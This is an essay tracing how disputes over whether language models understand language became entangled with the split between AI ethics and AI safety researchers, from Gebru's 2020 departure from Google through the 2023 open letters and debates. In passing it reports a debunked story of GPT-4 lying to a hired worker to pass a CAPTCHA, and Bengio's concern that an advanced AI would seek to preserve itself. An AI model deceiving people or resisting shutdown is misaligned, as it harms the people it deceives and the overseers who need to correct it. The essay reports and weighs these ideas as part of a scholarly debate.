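Gebru denied that she had resigned. In a post that Information Age quotes, she wrote that she had "asked for simple conditions first" and had said she would respond after her holiday. Google cut off her account before she got back. In another post, which NDTV quotes, she wrote that Dean had fired her for the email to the mailing list.

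The two accounts agree that Gebru set conditions and that Google refused them and ended her employment at once. Whether that was a resignation is partly a matter of wording, but Google chose the date. Dean's criticism of the paper looks weaker. The draft did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias, and it had 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Even by Dean's account, someone at Google had approved the paper before it went to the conference.

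More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a protest letter that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". NPR (2020) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for making some employees doubt that they had a place at the company. His memo described Gebru as having "left Google unhappily". According to The Next Web, Gebru objected that he was portraying her as an "angry Black woman" whom managers needed strategies to calm.

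Mitchell publicly criticised Google's conduct. In January 2021 she posted that an organisation that kept alienating Black women could either try to undo the damage or look for other Black people who would like it. Google locked her out of her account for five weeks and fired her on 19 February. The company told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). TRT World's *Google fires another lead AI ethics researcher* links her suspension to her complaints about how Google had treated Gebru. Both explanations could be true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against a critic. Samy Bengio, whom Gebru's email had credited with hiring 39% women, resigned, and Apple hired him that May.

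### How a claim about meaning joined a complaint about power

The octopus argument is logically independent of whether technology companies mistreat their critics. One connection between the two came from the paper's charge of misdirected research, which MIT Technology Review explained to a general audience in December 2020, three months before the paper came out. The article said that most AI researchers accept that language models do not really understand language, but that large companies keep investing in them because they can make money from models that manipulate language more accurately. On this account, the models' lack of understanding is a sign that profit is directing the research.

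The timing probably mattered more. Most people outside the field heard of the paper because Google had tried to stop it. Fortune (2020) wrote that Gebru's departure raised questions about whether the company was trying to conceal ethical concerns about an important technology. Bender, who had tenure, worried about "a chilling effect" on AI ethics research, since many of its top researchers worked for large technology companies. For readers who sympathised with Gebru, accepting the paper's description of language models became one way of taking her side, and Google's own descriptions of what its models could do began to sound like advertising.

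The dispute was between ethics researchers and a company, and neither Dean nor Gebru appealed to the dangers of superintelligence. The division between the ethics and safety communities already existed, but the dismissals gave people in the ethics community a new reason to distrust anyone who said that language models were becoming very capable. Safety researchers were also saying this, and some of them worked for the companies that built the models.

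### From "it does not understand" to "catastrophe is hype"

One argument that formed in these years was that because language models do not understand language, claims of great capability are hype. Talk of an AI catastrophe presupposes great capability, so by this argument it is part of the hype too.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made the best-documented case for the later steps. They started from the premise that many AI products do not work, rather than from a claim about meaning. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, and Brian Russell, one of the people accused, had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme although the pilot had a reported error rate of 100%.

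Raji and colleagues picked 283 incidents from a database of more than 800, all from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into types. Some products attempt an impossible task, such as detecting "criminality" in a face. In others, the engineers made mistakes or left out safety features. Some products work in testing but fail in use, and some never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

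Raji and colleagues complained that critics of AI tend to overlook all this and ask whether a system is fair, explainable or open to misuse as though it already worked. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims and turns them into a warning. Vinsel's example was research on disinformation, in which scholars had accepted the industry's boast that recommendation systems could control what people buy or how they vote. The notorious product of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, turned out to be "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores.

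Raji and colleagues put the fear of losing control of AI in the same category and called it "extremely premature". They argued that people who worry about giving a machine the wrong objective assume that the industry can get machines to carry out any objective it can state clearly.

Raji and colleagues also criticized the ethics community. A lot of fairness research looks for a balance between accuracy and fairness, which makes little sense if the system was never accurate. Auditors of hiring software check that it selects enough people from each protected group but rarely check that it can pick out good candidates. They also thought that people had exaggerated the threat of malicious actors flooding the internet with machine-written text, a threat that *Stochastic Parrots* had warned of.

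Vinsel, too, was mainly criticising other critics. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he accused progressive academics in a 2024 essay of preferring to study fashionable new technologies over those already doing harm. A Vice podcast page also applies his term to the fear that a general AI will fire all the nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

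The failures of software sold between 2012 and 2021 are good evidence about that software and the people who bought it, but they are weak evidence of what later systems can do. Language models improved enormously in the four years after Raji and colleagues wrote. Calling all talk of catastrophe hype is also a much stronger claim than calling it premature, which is a claim about timing. Companies may benefit when people think their products are dangerously powerful. That is a reason to check the warning, but the warning could still be true, just as a vaccine maker can profit from a real epidemic.

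The first step also needs the premise that a system without understanding can't be very capable. This premise is much less plausible if understanding requires communicative intent, as it does in Bender and Koller's definition, than if it requires a usable model of the world.

The catalogue of failures also supports a worry missing from the chain of reasoning. A machine that works badly can still cause a disaster if someone puts it in charge of something important, and the officials in Michigan and New York had shown how readily people do that.

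### From "capability is underrated" to "risk is underrated"

Samuel Bowman, who worked on language processing at New York University, agreed in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that hype was a real problem but thought researchers had overcorrected for it. He used "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems look less capable than they are.

One of his examples was a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who had altered the passages in a reading comprehension test in ways that fooled the best systems but not people. The strongest model they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on one of the altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 89 and 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems. Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. Five studied only BERT, released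 in 2018, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. The delay could matter a great deal, since on one test of common sense BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of much the same design, got 96% right.

Bowman accepted Bender and Koller's main claim, provided that meaning is defined as a relation between language and something outside it. But he pointed out that the claim implies little about how well a model performs. Under this definition, a translation program that had built a rich internal model of the world from text and consulted it for every sentence would still be translating without reference to meaning. Bowman found several papers that cited Bender and Koller as if they had shown that particular models did badly at particular tasks. Two researchers used the argument to justify a new way of adjusting a model's training, although the adjusted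 model would still learn from form alone and so, by the same argument, could not learn meaning either.

Bowman also questioned evidence in *Stochastic Parrots*. Test designers sometimes collect questions that a given model answers wrongly. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test made up entirely of its own mistakes, and similar models will also do badly. The paper cited results on data that researchers had filtered in a related way, and concluded that "no actual language understanding" was taking place. Bowman argued that such scores could be badly distorted and so could not support a conclusion about what the models could do.

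Bowman thought underclaiming would hurt people who care about present harms. A manager can often see that a résumé-screening system is useful to the company. If a researcher says the system understands nothing, the manager has little reason to trust that researcher's next claim, that the system discriminates, even if that claim is true. Bowman listed bias, the neglect of minority languages and the concentration of power among the field's current problems, and saw no reason to think larger models would solve bias.

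He also worried that people who denied the progress in language technology would be slow to prepare for its effects. If the technology kept improving, it could upend medicine, law and education and make mass surveillance more effective. He then summarised the literature on catastrophic risk for colleagues who rarely read it. Much of it is the argument about goals and power that the safety community had been making for years. But the first hypothesis on his list would have been familiar to Gebru's supporters. It was that companies or governments with highly capable AI would become almost impossible to hold to account, partly because they would need fewer skilled workers.

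People can also use Bowman's paper to argue that because researchers underrate the rising capability of language models, they underrate the risk as well. People who underrate a system's abilities will probably underrate whatever dangers those abilities bring, but that doesn't mean the dangers are large. That conclusion also requires that control will fail to keep pace with capability, which can't be established by evidence that sceptics misjudged GPT-3. Bowman called none of the arguments for catastrophe conclusive. He wrote that if they rested on misunderstandings, language researchers would do everyone a service by correcting the record before money and regulation went to the wrong place.

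*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* are easier to reconcile than the arguments people built from them. A tenant-screening product can be worthless while a laboratory's newest model is better than its critics suppose. Bowman thanked Raji, along with the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, among the people whose conversation had helped him develop his ideas. But he reported that language researchers in general had very little contact with people who worked on long-term risk.

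### Understanding without sentience

In December 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google Research, published *Do large language models understand us?*, an essay based on his conversations with LaMDA, an experimental Google language model for dialogue. He wrote that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". Since nobody can observe another being's inner state directly, he argued, people judge it by interacting with that being. He saw no objective way to decide when an "it" becomes a "who".

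This argument defends the idea of understanding as competence, but he was hardly a spokesman for the safety community. *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, which he wrote in 2017 with Mitchell and the psychologist Alexander Todorov, criticised software that claims to read character from faces. A person could evidently believe that language models understand and also care about the harms that concerned Google's Ethical AI team.

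In June 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, believed LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had started talking to the model to test it for hate speech. He published an edited conversation with it. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA's answer was yes. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July.

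Agüera y Arcas was one of two Google managers who had examined and dismissed Lemoine's evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Many safety researchers also rejected the claim. A model trained to continue text tends to follow the lead of the person it is talking to, so its answer to a leading question about sentience is weak evidence. The safety researchers' own argument did not depend on LaMDA being sentient.

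Gebru and Mitchell wrote in *The Washington Post* that they had warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient. *Stochastic Parrots* had described readers who see a mind behind fluent text, and the LaMDA affair fitted that description. Bender's web page of press coverage, also titled *Stochastic Parrots*, includes an article on LaMDA from Vice's technology site with the headline "Google's AI Isn't Sentient, But It Is Biased and Terrible". The headline's two claims are independent, but by then journalists were used to seeing them together. Most people in both AI ethics and AI safety agreed that LaMDA was not sentient.

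### Piper's two factions

Baum and others had described the division for academic readers. In August 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper described it for the general public in a Vox article, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. Piper wrote that people in AI ethics tended to concentrate on privacy and on biased systems, such as one that refuses women a credit limit it would give equally qualified men. People in AI alignment, she wrote, worried that oversight and training methods would stop working as systems grew more powerful, and that humanity would end up handing its future to machines whose goals people did not understand.

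Piper thought the two groups often worked on similar problems, because both dealt with powerful systems that nobody fully understood or could always audit. She compared them with climate scientists. Researchers who study today's heat waves do not usually condemn colleagues who model the worst outcomes of the next century, and the modellers do not call work on heat waves a waste of time.

Her case for worrying about advanced AI did not depend on a high opinion of the systems of 2022. She called them "stupid" in a sense, and said they posed only limited dangers partly because they lacked a good model of the world. She was concerned that people were working hard to give them one. She therefore combined a sceptical view of existing models with the safety community's view of future ones, which neither chain of reasoning allows for.

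### What language researchers believed

The best evidence on whether opinion had already divided into two camps comes from a survey conducted in May and June 2022. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people who work on natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with contested statements and what share of their colleagues they expected to agree. The organisers were not neutral. Julian Michael had written the long essay on the octopus argument, and Bowman was a co-author of the survey paper.

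Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only those 327, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that condition. About 67% were men and 73% worked in universities. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the field's main professional association, while researchers from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of the sample and 26% of the association. More than a third had heard of the survey on Twitter, where much of the dispute was taking place.

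The statement about understanding was that a generative model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should. Among respondents, 51% agreed with the statement, and they had predicted that 49% would. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from sources such as images or sensors. The statement concerned what some model could do in principle, so a person could agree with it and still think that no model of 2022 understood language.

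Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century that is "at least as bad as an all ...". Several commented that they would have agreed with milder wording. Others objected to the idea that software makes decisions at all, because people choose its data and design and decide where to use it.

Respondents judged the split over understanding accurately, but they were badly wrong about some related questions.

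| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Better data and accuracy could in principle solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
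| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

Respondents' largest error was overestimating their colleagues' faith in scale. They thought nearly half believed that bigger versions of existing methods would be enough, when only about one in six did. Sceptics who felt they were resisting a consensus in favour of scale were part of a large majority, at least among the people who answered.

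Michael and colleagues also measured how closely the answers were related, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to think that recent progress was leading towards artificial general intelligence (0.42) and less likely to think the field focused too much on scale (−0.35).

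Answers on understanding and catastrophe were much more weakly correlated, if at all. The pair is not among the 20 strongest correlations between questions on different topics, the weakest of which is 0.28, so its correlation can be no larger than about 0.28 in either direction. Even at that level, one answer would account for only about 8% of the variation in the other. A slight positive correlation is still possible, because people who thought the field was moving towards general AI were somewhat more likely to find a catastrophe plausible and also more likely to think that language models could understand.

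Michael and colleagues found that belief in machine understanding clustered with enthusiasm for scale. Belief in a possible catastrophe was in a different cluster, with the views that most research in the field was of dubious scientific value and that its future effect on the world would not be good. The differences between men and women also did not fit the familiar pairing of belief in understanding with concern about catastrophe. Women were less likely than men to say that a text-only model could understand language (37% against 58%), but 46% of women thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of the whole sample. Among respondents who identified as members of an under-represented minority, 53% did.

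These respondents may not have shared the safety community's fears, because the statement did not say how the catastrophe would come about. Someone could agree because a superhuman system might pursue its own goals, or because a general might trust a defective one. Michael and colleagues suggested that women and minorities might have been thinking of the harm AI was already doing to people like them. If so, evidence of present harm was making some people more worried about catastrophe, the opposite of what the distraction argument implies.

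The survey also helps to explain how doubts about understanding became linked to complaints about corporate power. Some 74% of respondents thought private firms had too much influence on the field, and those who did also tended to think it focused too much on scale (0.43), the strongest link between any two topics. Respondents who doubted that models could understand tended to share that view of scale, but the direct link between their doubts and concern about corporate influence was too weak to make the list of 20. The two groups seem to have shared a disapproval of ever larger models, which *Stochastic Parrots* had argued against.

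Most of these researchers probably belonged to neither the ethics nor the safety community, so their answers can't show how far the best-known advocates had split into the two camps. But careers were beginning to diverge. When the survey appeared in conference proceedings (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), it listed Bowman at both New York University and Anthropic, an AI company co-founded by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By then Gebru was running her own research institute.

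## Open letters and public quarrels, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, people who had never followed language model research had opinions on whether a chatbot understood them, and researchers who had argued at conferences and on Twitter took their disputes to open letters, newspaper interviews and a stage in Toronto. Understanding was the main subject of some of these quarrels, but it barely came up in others.

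### Where the scholarly debate stood in March

In March 2023 the journal PNAS published *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, by Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer. Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, is not the Margaret Mitchell whom Google dismissed. She and Krakauer recalled that until recently AI researchers had generally agreed that machines do not understand their data as people do. Face recognition software, for instance, does not know that faces are parts of bodies. LLMs ended this agreement. Among the sceptics, Jacob Browning and LeCun had written in 2022 that a system trained only on language would always fall short of human intelligence, even if trained "until the heat death of the universe".

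Mitchell and Krakauer described human understanding as based on concepts, which are compact mental models of what causes what. For example, as astronomers moved from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, their models became simpler and closer to the causes. LLMs may or may not build such concepts from text, and some sceptics think even asking is a category error. Mitchell and Krakauer also raised the possibility that an LLM without such concepts could still use its enormous store of correlations to do whatever understanding lets people do.

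They thought existing tests could not settle whether language models understand. A psychologist can assume that a person who passes a reasoning test has the relevant concept, because no person could pass by absorbing billions of correlations between words, but an LLM might. They suggested that machines may have their own "modes of understanding", which work best where there is a lot of recorded knowledge, while people do better with little data and clear causes.

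If correlations alone can produce the abilities that understanding gives people, a system that understands nothing could be as dangerous as one that understands a great deal. For anyone worried about catastrophe, whether models understand would then matter less than it seems to.

In the same month, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long report on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and resting the laptop on top of them. It also wrote code that drew a unicorn, and when the researchers deleted the horn from the code, GPT-4 put it back in the right place. They described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system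 whose abilities are roughly as broad as a person's.

Bubeck and colleagues hoped readers would stop asking whether GPT-4 truly understood and ask instead how much more there was to understanding than improvising this well. This treats understanding as competent behaviour, and they acknowledged that they had not tried to explain how GPT-4 produced that behaviour. Microsoft, their employer, had also invested billions in OpenAI, and outsiders could not test the version of GPT-4 in the report. The examples were impressive, but a sceptic who thought GPT-4 relied on correlations had no reason to change their mind.

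### The pause letter and the reply

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* was an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on existential risk. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Russell, Bengio (a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal) and Elon Musk signed the letter, which eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

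The signatories based their statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" on the *Sparks* report and OpenAI's report on GPT-4. They asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or become nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace humanity. They did not ask whether language models understand language. The word "understand" occurs once in the letter, in a complaint that nobody, including the people who build the systems, can understand them.

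The letter's first footnote cited *Stochastic Parrots* as part of the research showing that AI poses profound risks, which displeased its authors. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also objected to the letter's priorities: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

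On 31 March Margaret Mitchell, Bender, Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply to the letter calling for an AI pause. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, and noted that they had proposed the same things in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argued that the harms of AI are already happening, that people and corporations cause them by deploying automated systems, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

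They also objected to the group behind the letter, the Future of Life Institute, which they called a "longtermist organization" in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces. Longtermists hold that people who may live in the far future should count heavily in decisions made today. The reply associated the institute with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

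Whether language models understand was a background issue in this exchange. Researchers who think a language model joins words together without reference to meaning will find talk of "digital minds" absurd, and *Stochastic Parrots* had warned that fluent text leads readers to imagine a mind. But the rest of the reply would hold even if GPT-4 understood every word it wrote, because companies would still be responsible for what they released and would still be underpaying the people who label their data.

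The letter also asked for something close to what *Stochastic Parrots* had wanted. The paper had asked whether language models could be too big, and the letter called on companies to stop making them bigger, at least for a while. Its signatories also objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions. The two groups might have agreed on a joint text if they had differed mainly over what to do, but they disagreed mostly about the reasons for acting and about who should be heard. The parrot metaphor had become a quick way to show which side of that disagreement someone was on.

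### Hinton's argument from prediction

In May Geoffrey Hinton left Google. He had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, so newspapers treated his warnings about AI as a defection. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* quotes him as saying that he was 75 and had decided to retire anyway, but had also become "acutely aware" of an existential threat at the beginning of 2023.

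Hinton, unlike the pause letter's signatories, made understanding central to the case. When people told him that a language model was only a kind of autocomplete, he agreed that it predicts the next word but denied that this was a reason to think it didn't understand. Training pushes the network to predict as accurately as it can. Counting which words tend to follow which helps to some extent, but most sentences longer than a few words are new, so the counts soon stop being useful. Hinton argued that to predict much better, the network has to work out what the text is about.

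His favourite example was a puzzle he gave GPT-4. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. To get this right, something in the system has to combine the fading time with the deadline and work out that the yellow rooms don't need repainting.

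This is a good argument against the claim that predicting words and understanding them are opposites. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 understood the puzzle. Mitchell and Krakauer's worry still applies, since a network with hundreds of billions of parameters could have some other way of reaching the answer, and one puzzle cannot rule that out. The argument also doesn't address Bender and Koller's definition, because a model could represent paint, rooms and deadlines very well and still have no communicative intent.

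Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) excerpts a New Statesman interview in which Harry Lambert asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his view of the risk. Hinton replied that LeCun thought his view was rubbish, and that the disagreement depended on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. Hinton thought it did. LeCun held that a system has to act on the physical world in order to understand it. Hinton said this was hard on astrophysicists, who can't act on black holes. His point about black holes is fair, although astrophysicists have spent their lives acting on other things.

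Hinton was wrong that everything depended on whether ChatGPT understands. Someone can agree that it does and still see no reason to think it would want power or that people would fail to stop it. Hinton did argue for this further step, and MIT Sloan quotes the short version: "Smart things can outsmart us." But that argument is about how capable and how controllable future systems will be. ChatGPT's understanding would be evidence about their capability, but little evidence about whether people could control them.

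Hinton's warnings also revived an old grievance. Analytics India Magazine noted that he had not taken up the concerns of Google's ethics researchers while he worked there. When CNN asked him about this in May, he said that their concerns were less existentially serious than his own. Gebru's supporters took his answer as confirmation of the distraction argument from one of the people it criticized.

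### One sentence, and a consensus that never came

In a one-sentence statement published on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

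The sentence does not mention understanding or explain how AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it whether they expected a machine with its own goals, a terrorist using AI, or something else. This vagueness attracted signatures, much as the vague wording of the 2022 survey had let respondents with very different fears agree that a catastrophe was plausible. It also left the ethics community with nothing to agree with, whereas the pause letter had at least mentioned propaganda and jobs.

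In June Hinton discussed catastrophic risk with Ng, who had dismissed such fears in 2015. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2024) quotes Hinton on whether models understand: "Clearly, some people believe they do". In a post about the conversation, Ng wrote that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had on warming. He wrote that they should start by agreeing on key technical questions, such as whether AI models understand the world. He and Hinton both thought that they do.

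The exchange between Ng and Hinton presented understanding more plainly than any other that year as a step towards settling the argument about risk. But the two already shared a view on understanding, as Ng recommended, and still disagreed about the danger. Ng opposed the pause and did not think that AI posed a meaningful risk of extinction. The comparison with climate science is also imperfect. Climate scientists could agree because they were measuring the same things, while two people who say that a model understands may be making different claims.

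The FAccT conference met in Chicago the same month, and scholars there also issued a statement on AI harms and policy. They welcomed the growing calls to protect the public from AI and said their research had long anticipated the harms, such as biased algorithms that deny people health care and language models that spread misinformation. They wrote that harms come from systems at every level of complexity and capability, and urged policymakers to use existing tools. Their argument did not depend on whether LLMs understand, since on their account even a crude system can do serious harm.

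### The Munk Debate

On 22 June the Munk Debates, a long-running Canadian series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a Toronto concert hall, where about three thousand people could watch. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion. LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The Hub interviewed all four shortly beforehand, and the interviews show how little two people needed to agree on to argue the same side.

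Mitchell came closest to resting her case on understanding. She said that people learn how the world works by acting on it with their bodies from infancy, and that much of this knowledge is not written down anywhere, so a language model cannot have it. She added that existing systems had no desires or agency. Her example of hype was a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a worker and lied to them to get past a CAPTCHA. When she looked into it, she found that a person had prompted GPT-4 throughout, suggested using a hired worker, and done all the typing. She allowed that AI could magnify bias and disinformation and might disrupt economies, but she thought society had too many layers of protection for any of this to destroy it.

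LeCun agreed that language models were missing essential components. But he expected engineers to build machines as intelligent as people and to make them safe, as they had done with jet engines. He compared asking how to do this in 2023 to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said that baboons have that wish because they evolved in hierarchies, that orangutans don't have it, and that the cleverest humans are not generally the ones who want to lead.

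Bengio, on the other side, also thought that existing systems lacked some ingredients, particularly slow, deliberate reasoning. He did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself. But researchers around the world were trying to supply what was missing, and he could not say whether they would need a few years or decades. He feared that people would misuse such a machine. He also feared the machine itself, because nearly any goal would give it a reason to preserve itself. Tegmark added that even without any misbehaviour by the machine, companies and armies that handed their decisions to AI might outcompete those that didn't, until people were no longer in charge of anything.

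Of the four, only Mitchell cited models' lack of understanding as a reason to think they were not dangerous, and it was not her only reason. Bengio could accept much of what she said about existing models without changing his mind. They differed over how long models would lack understanding and what would happen once they gained it.

At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three percentage points against the motion, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The voting system failed at the end of the evening and the organisers had to collect votes by email, so such a small change may mean nothing.

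### Distraction, and the case for common causes

Five days after the debate, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas cite two of its charges in a 2024 paper that collects complaints from both sides of the quarrel. Neither charge depends on whether a language model understands anything. The first is that talk of extinction lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion of risk and regulation. The second is that such talk makes AI sound enormously powerful, which encourages countries to race for it.

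The strongest version of the distraction argument doesn't depend on whether language models understand, or on catastrophe being impossible. It starts from the fact that legislators, journalists and funders have limited time. Catastrophe easily takes more than its share, because a small chance of extinction can seem to outweigh any number of people wrongly refused a loan. Talk of catastrophe also shifts blame to the machine from the people in companies who decided to build and sell it, and makes those same people look like the experts governments should consult. Finally, it directs the law at systems that don't exist yet. The pause letter is a fair example. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the pause would not affect systems already on the market, which are the ones that harm people now.

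The usual reply is that present and future harms have the same causes. Companies release systems without proper testing because competitors would otherwise release theirs first. Nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong, and developers cannot reliably make a system do what they intend. Bristow and colleagues find that people in both communities recognise these causes and support many of the same remedies. The signatories of the pause letter had themselves asked for audits and liability when AI causes harm. In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address current and future harms together.

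This reply is convincing about audits and liability. A court that can make a company pay for a discriminatory hiring tool can also make it pay for damage an agent does on its own. The reply is weaker about research money, since a grant for detecting deception by superhuman systems does not help the people whom Michigan's software falsely accused of fraud. It also fails for any rule that applies only to the largest models, because software like Michigan's would fall far below the threshold. The two sides therefore conflict over some resources but hardly at all over others. Researchers later ran experiments to test whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

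Some safety advocates thought the complaint wasn't really about resources. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, called it a thinly disguised fight over group status. That may be true of some people who make the complaint, but an argument can be sound whatever the motives of the person making it.

### Was there ever one group to split?

By July, journalists were asking about a "schism" between the two communities. Bender replied in an essay, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, denying that AI ethics and AI safety had ever been one community that could split. She criticized the safety side harshly. In a line that Bristow and colleagues quote, she explained its interest in extinction by saying that elites will probably not suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

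Bender is mostly right about the history. Audits of face recognition and speculation about an intelligence explosion came from different people with different training, and Baum was already describing factions in 2018. But the two groups did have ties. The first AIES conference put value alignment and bias in successive hours under one chair, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by safety researchers, supported work on fairness. If the groups were never one field, the argument about language models could not have split them, but it could have weakened these ties by making them less willing to talk to each other.

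By the autumn, each side had a prominent speaker who put understanding first. On 27 October Hinton lectured in Toronto on existential risk and whether LLMs understand what they are doing, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports. Twelve days later, at a children's hospital in the same city, Bender said in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023) that language models "only mimic language use, without understanding", that they also absorb and amplify bias, and that there were almost no appropriate uses for them. Someone who attended both lectures could easily have concluded that views about understanding and views about danger went together. Hinton encouraged this impression in *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, where he says the public is not more scared partly because of the "crazy idea"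 that LLMs are just stochastic parrots.

Bristow and colleagues think these views only appear to come as a set. They describe two stereotypes, Ethics and Alignment, and argue that few people match either. They list nine fundamental disagreements about AI, including whether it will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic and whether openly released models are a risk. A person's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others. The list does not include whether language models understand. Besides these two groups, Bristow and colleagues count open-source developers, security professionals, people who want faster progress, and people outside the rich countries whom neither camp represents well.

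Their collection of grievances includes one complaint from each side about what models can do, but most of the bitterness was about how people had behaved. The Ethics side complains about the other side's weak evidence and inflated view of the technology, and also about its narrow membership, its integrity, its money and its treatment of critics. Some on the Ethics side trace the whole safety agenda to a group of ideologies for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. The Alignment side complains that its critics attack people's character and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering that someone might build autonomous agents out of them.

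Bristow and colleagues worry that the stereotypes of the two camps could come true. In what political scientists call "sorting", people's opinions on separate questions come to line up with their group, so fewer people hold mixed views and each group finds the other harder to understand. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people say publicly when they agree with the other side. They cite evidence that views on AI are too varied to fit two camps, but they know of no attempt to map those views comprehensively, so it is hard to say how many people hold mixed ones. They also accept that the two groups do differ about how likely uncontrollable AI is, so it would be safer to call the divide exaggerated than false.

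### People who held the wrong combination

Several of the year's best-known participants did not fit the stereotypes.

| | Do LLMs understand? (view in 2023) | Could advanced AI cause a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | Yes |
| Ng | Yes | Not persuaded |
| Bengio | They lack important ingredients | Yes |
| Russell | Nobody knows what goes on inside them | Yes |
| Marcus | No | Yes |
| LeCun | Only in a shallow way | No, people will keep control |
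| Melanie Mitchell | Not as people do | No threat on an existential scale |
| Bender | No | Rejects the idea as fantasy |

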